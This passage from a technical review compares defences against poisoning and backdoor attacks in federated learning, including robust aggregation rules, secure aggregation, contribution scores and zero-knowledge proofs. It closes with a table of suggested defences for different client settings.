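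Multi-Krum did best against the fixed trigger, but Dao and colleagues gave it the number of malicious updates in each round. FLDetector had identical detection figures under all five attacks in the study, which suggests that its decisions hardly depended on the attack. Both FLAME and FLDetector were far less accurate at detection than their designers had reported.

It is less certain that FLAME and BackdoorIndicator were worse than no defence. Dao and colleagues found that a low server learning rate, which shrinks each change to the global model, makes a backdoor grow more slowly but last longer. With plain averaging, the fixed-trigger backdoor grew slowly and survived 263 rounds after the attack, compared with 6 for the median and 20 for the trimmed mean. Different learning rates may therefore explain part of the gap.

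Errors in code can distort such comparisons too. Dao and colleagues found one published attack that used the same data for training and testing, and another whose code impaired the defence it was meant to evade.

### When the server cannot see individual updates

Secure aggregation prevents the server from computing any of these scores for individual clients. In a common version, pairs of clients agree on random masks that cancel in the sum. Suppose three clients have updates of 0.2, 0.3 and −10, and their masks are 6.9, −3.7 and −3.2. The server receives 7.1, −3.4 and −13.2. It can add these to get the correct total of −9.5, but it can't tell from them which client's update was −10.

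The conflict also affects defenses other than outlier filters. According to *CQSA* (2026), Krum, the median, the trimmed mean and MESAS all need individual updates in readable form. *Pushing Forward Multi-Secret-Key Homomorphic Encryption for Private Average Aggregation* (2026) describes it as unclear whether robust rules are compatible with existing secure aggregation methods, which mainly compute sums.

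Clients can still prove facts about their hidden updates with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *Keyed Provenance Watermarking with Complementary Lattice-Based Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning* (2026) explains that a client can use one to prove that the length of its update is within a set limit. This would stop the client with −10, but not one that sends a harmful update of ordinary length.

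Another approach gives the server the sum of the updates from each of several overlapping groups of clients. If the groups that perform badly have one member in common, that client is the likely attacker. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* mentions FedGT, a system of this kind. Clients lose some privacy because each client's update is hidden among fewer others.

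Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, developed the two contribution scores mentioned earlier for federations of organisations. Under secure aggregation, the server knows only the model before the round, $M_0$, and the model after it, $M$. Client $i$ also knows its own contribution $U_i$, so it can build $M_0 + U_i$ and $M - U_i$. It measures the accuracy $v$ of these models on a shared test set and reports the results. The Fair-Private score is proportional to

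$$\alpha_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big\{[v(M) - v(M-U_i)] + [v(M_0+U_i) - v(M_0)]\big\},$$

which averages the effect of removing the client from the full group and of adding it to the starting model. With nine clients, the ranking had a correlation of 0.89 to 0.94 with approximate Shapley values on four image datasets, compared with 0.55 to 0.82 for leave-one-out.

But each client reports on itself and can lie. The Everybody-Else score therefore uses only the other clients' reports. If client $j$ reports $h_j = [v(M) - v(M_0+U_j)] + [v(M-U_j) - v(M_0)]$, the score of client $i$ among $N$ clients is

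$$\mathrm{EE}_i = v(M)\,\frac{\sum_{j \ne i} h_j}{(N-1)\sum_j h_j}.$$

This does not protect an outlier filter. The difference between two clients' scores is proportional to $h_j - h_i$, so a client can still change its position relative to the others by changing its own report. In an example from Jaramillo Velez and colleagues, client A contributes nothing, and the three clients' reports of 6, 4 and 2 give scores of 0.75, 1.00 and 1.25. If A falsely reports 4, the scores become 0.90, 0.90 and 1.20, and A has the same score as B.

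Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a client can lower other clients' scores, and suggest screening clients' reports for outliers or taking their median. They designed the scores for selfish clients that train honestly, and tested detection with one label-flipping client among clients with IID data. Even with a correct score, the server can only repeat the aggregation without the flagged client or exclude that client from later rounds, because it can't remove one update from a finished sum.

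*FLock* (Chen, Dong and colleagues) instead divides the computation among several aggregators. Each client keeps only the sign of each value in its update and splits the signs into random-looking shares, one for each aggregator. Working on the shares, the aggregators compute a median, count how many of each client's signs differ from it, and weight the clients accordingly. Since only signs remain, enlarging an update has no effect. With 25 aggregators and 100 clients, one aggregation took under two minutes and about 5 gigabytes of communication. The system assumes that aggregators follow the protocol and that data are IID, so it is a poor fit for hospitals with very different patients.

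### Proving that the server ran its filter

Clients may also distrust the server, which could exclude a competitor's update by calling it an outlier. Zero-knowledge proofs can address this, but the server in the two systems below still sees every update.

Han and colleagues have the server prove that it applied CustodianFL's two stages correctly. Generating a proof took 33 seconds for a small image model and 100 seconds for a larger one, and a client could check it in 3 milliseconds. The proof covers only the one layer that the filter examines.

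In *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, each client first commits to its update by publishing a sealed value that it can't change later. The server then proves that it compared every committed update with the average, excluded those with a cosine similarity below the threshold, and averaged the rest, so it can't secretly omit or replace an update. The proof hides which clients the server rejected and how many, so attackers get no feedback on how close they came to the cut-off. Generating and checking the proofs took minutes at the scale of the tests, and average accuracy loss under attack was below 4%.

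The computation needed for proofs influenced the choice of filter. Sorting takes a lot of computation to prove, which rules out a median over every parameter of a large model. Interquartile-range fences also require sorting, but only of one score per client, so they would probably need much less. The researchers also offer a version that uses the mean similarity as its threshold, but acknowledge that this could exclude up to half of the clients when all are honest. The proof would still be valid in that case, because it shows only that the server followed its rule, even if the rule is poor.

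### Limiting influence without naming culprits

A filter produces a list of suspicious clients, which is useful if the operator can investigate them. Clipping, the median, the trimmed mean and Krum limit an attacker's influence without producing such a list.

Dao and colleagues tested these rules against the fixed trigger in two ways. In the first, attackers sent poisoned updates whenever the server selected them over 300 rounds. In the second, all of them attacked in a single round with greatly enlarged updates. The table gives the backdoor's success on CIFAR-10 (%):

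| Rule | Attack over many rounds | Enlarged updates in one round |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 58 | 99 |
| Clipping | 49 | 0 |
| Median | 60 | 50 |
| Trimmed mean | 83 | 1 |
| Krum | 5 | 76 |

Clipping and the trimmed mean stopped the enlarged updates but did little against the persistent attack, in which each update was only slightly unusual. Krum stopped the persistent attack but tended to select one of the enlarged updates, because they were close to one another.

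The guarantees for the median, the trimmed mean and Krum also weaken as models grow. *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) notes that their worst-case bias is at least on the order of $\sqrt{\epsilon d}$, where $\epsilon$ is the share of corrupted updates and $d$ the number of parameters. Small permitted shifts add up across parameters, so a model with 100 times as many parameters can end up ten times as far from the honest average.

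An operator can also combine a filter with a cap on the length of each client's update, which limits the influence of attackers that the filter misses. The cap is the easiest of these measures to use with secure aggregation.

### Switching to a robust rule after an alarm

Some systems use FedAvg until they detect an attack. *FedMon* (2025), which monitors computer clusters, can then switch to Krum. Alhelou, Singh and Wang tested such a switch in *Adaptive Federated Learning Defense Against Byzantine Attacks and Concept Drift in IIoT*, using five Raspberry Pi computers that jointly trained a model to detect network intrusions.

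Their server always uses FedAvg in the first round. In each later round, it measures the length of each client's parameter vector. If any length is more than one standard deviation above the mean, the server raises an alarm and uses Krum for that round, with the number of outliers as its estimate of the number of attackers.

With two of the five clients malicious (40%), the average F1 score was 0.828, compared with 0.837 in attack-free simulations. In a separate simulation with 40% attackers, FedAvg's score fell to 0.43, the score of a model that labels all traffic as an attack. However, the 0.828 is an average over only four rounds, and the first had no attackers. The score also dropped each round after the first, from 0.836 to 0.831, 0.824 and then 0.820.

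The server raised the alarm in every round after the first, so the test never showed it returning to FedAvg. The server would seldom return to FedAvg even without an attack. If five honest clients have normally distributed lengths, at least one exceeds this threshold in 80% to 90% of rounds, depending on how the software computes the standard deviation.

Frequent alarms also remove the expected time saving. Detection took 2 to 3 seconds, FedAvg 1 second and Krum 8 seconds. Over the four rounds, these times average about 8 seconds per round, the same as using Krum every time, although Alhelou and colleagues report 4 to 5 seconds.

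Krum is a doubtful fallback for so few clients. Blanchard and colleagues' proof that it withstands $f$ attackers requires more than $2f+2$ clients, or at least seven for two attackers. Among five clients, two attackers that send identical models would be each other's nearest neighbours, and Krum might select one of them. The two attackers in this test used different methods, one enlarging its updates and the other reversing signs. In simulations with 50% attackers, the F1 score fell to 0.43.

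### Choosing a defence

No published test compares all these options in one setting, so the choices in the table are judgements. All except the last row assume that the server can see individual updates. The last row also applies to organisations if secure aggregation is mandatory.

When the clients are a few known organisations, the operator can telephone any that the filter flags, so the filter can serve as an alarm even where automatic removal would be too risky. A robust z-score suits this setting better than interquartile-range fences or an ordinary z-score because it still works when four of ten clients collude. When the clients are phones, attackers are probably a small share and most clients have no useful record, so capping the size of every update and regularly testing the global model are better suited.

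| Clients | Validation set | Data | Sensible choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few known organisations | Yes | Similar | One-sided robust z-score on validation loss, with a minimum MAD and a cap on update length |
| Few known organisations | Yes | Dissimilar | Accuracy per class as an alarm for people to investigate, with centred clipping and no automatic removal |
| Few known organisations | No | Similar | Robust z-scores on both distance and direction, with a cap on update length |
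| Few known organisations | No | Dissimilar | Centred clipping, with contracts and audits in place of a filter |
| Many phones | Yes | Similar | Cap on update length, a filter calibrated on attack-free rounds, and a return to an earlier model if accuracy falls |
| Many phones | Yes | Dissimilar | Cap on update length, with tests of the global model on every class |
| Many phones | No | Either | Secure aggregation, with proofs from clients that their updates are within the cap |
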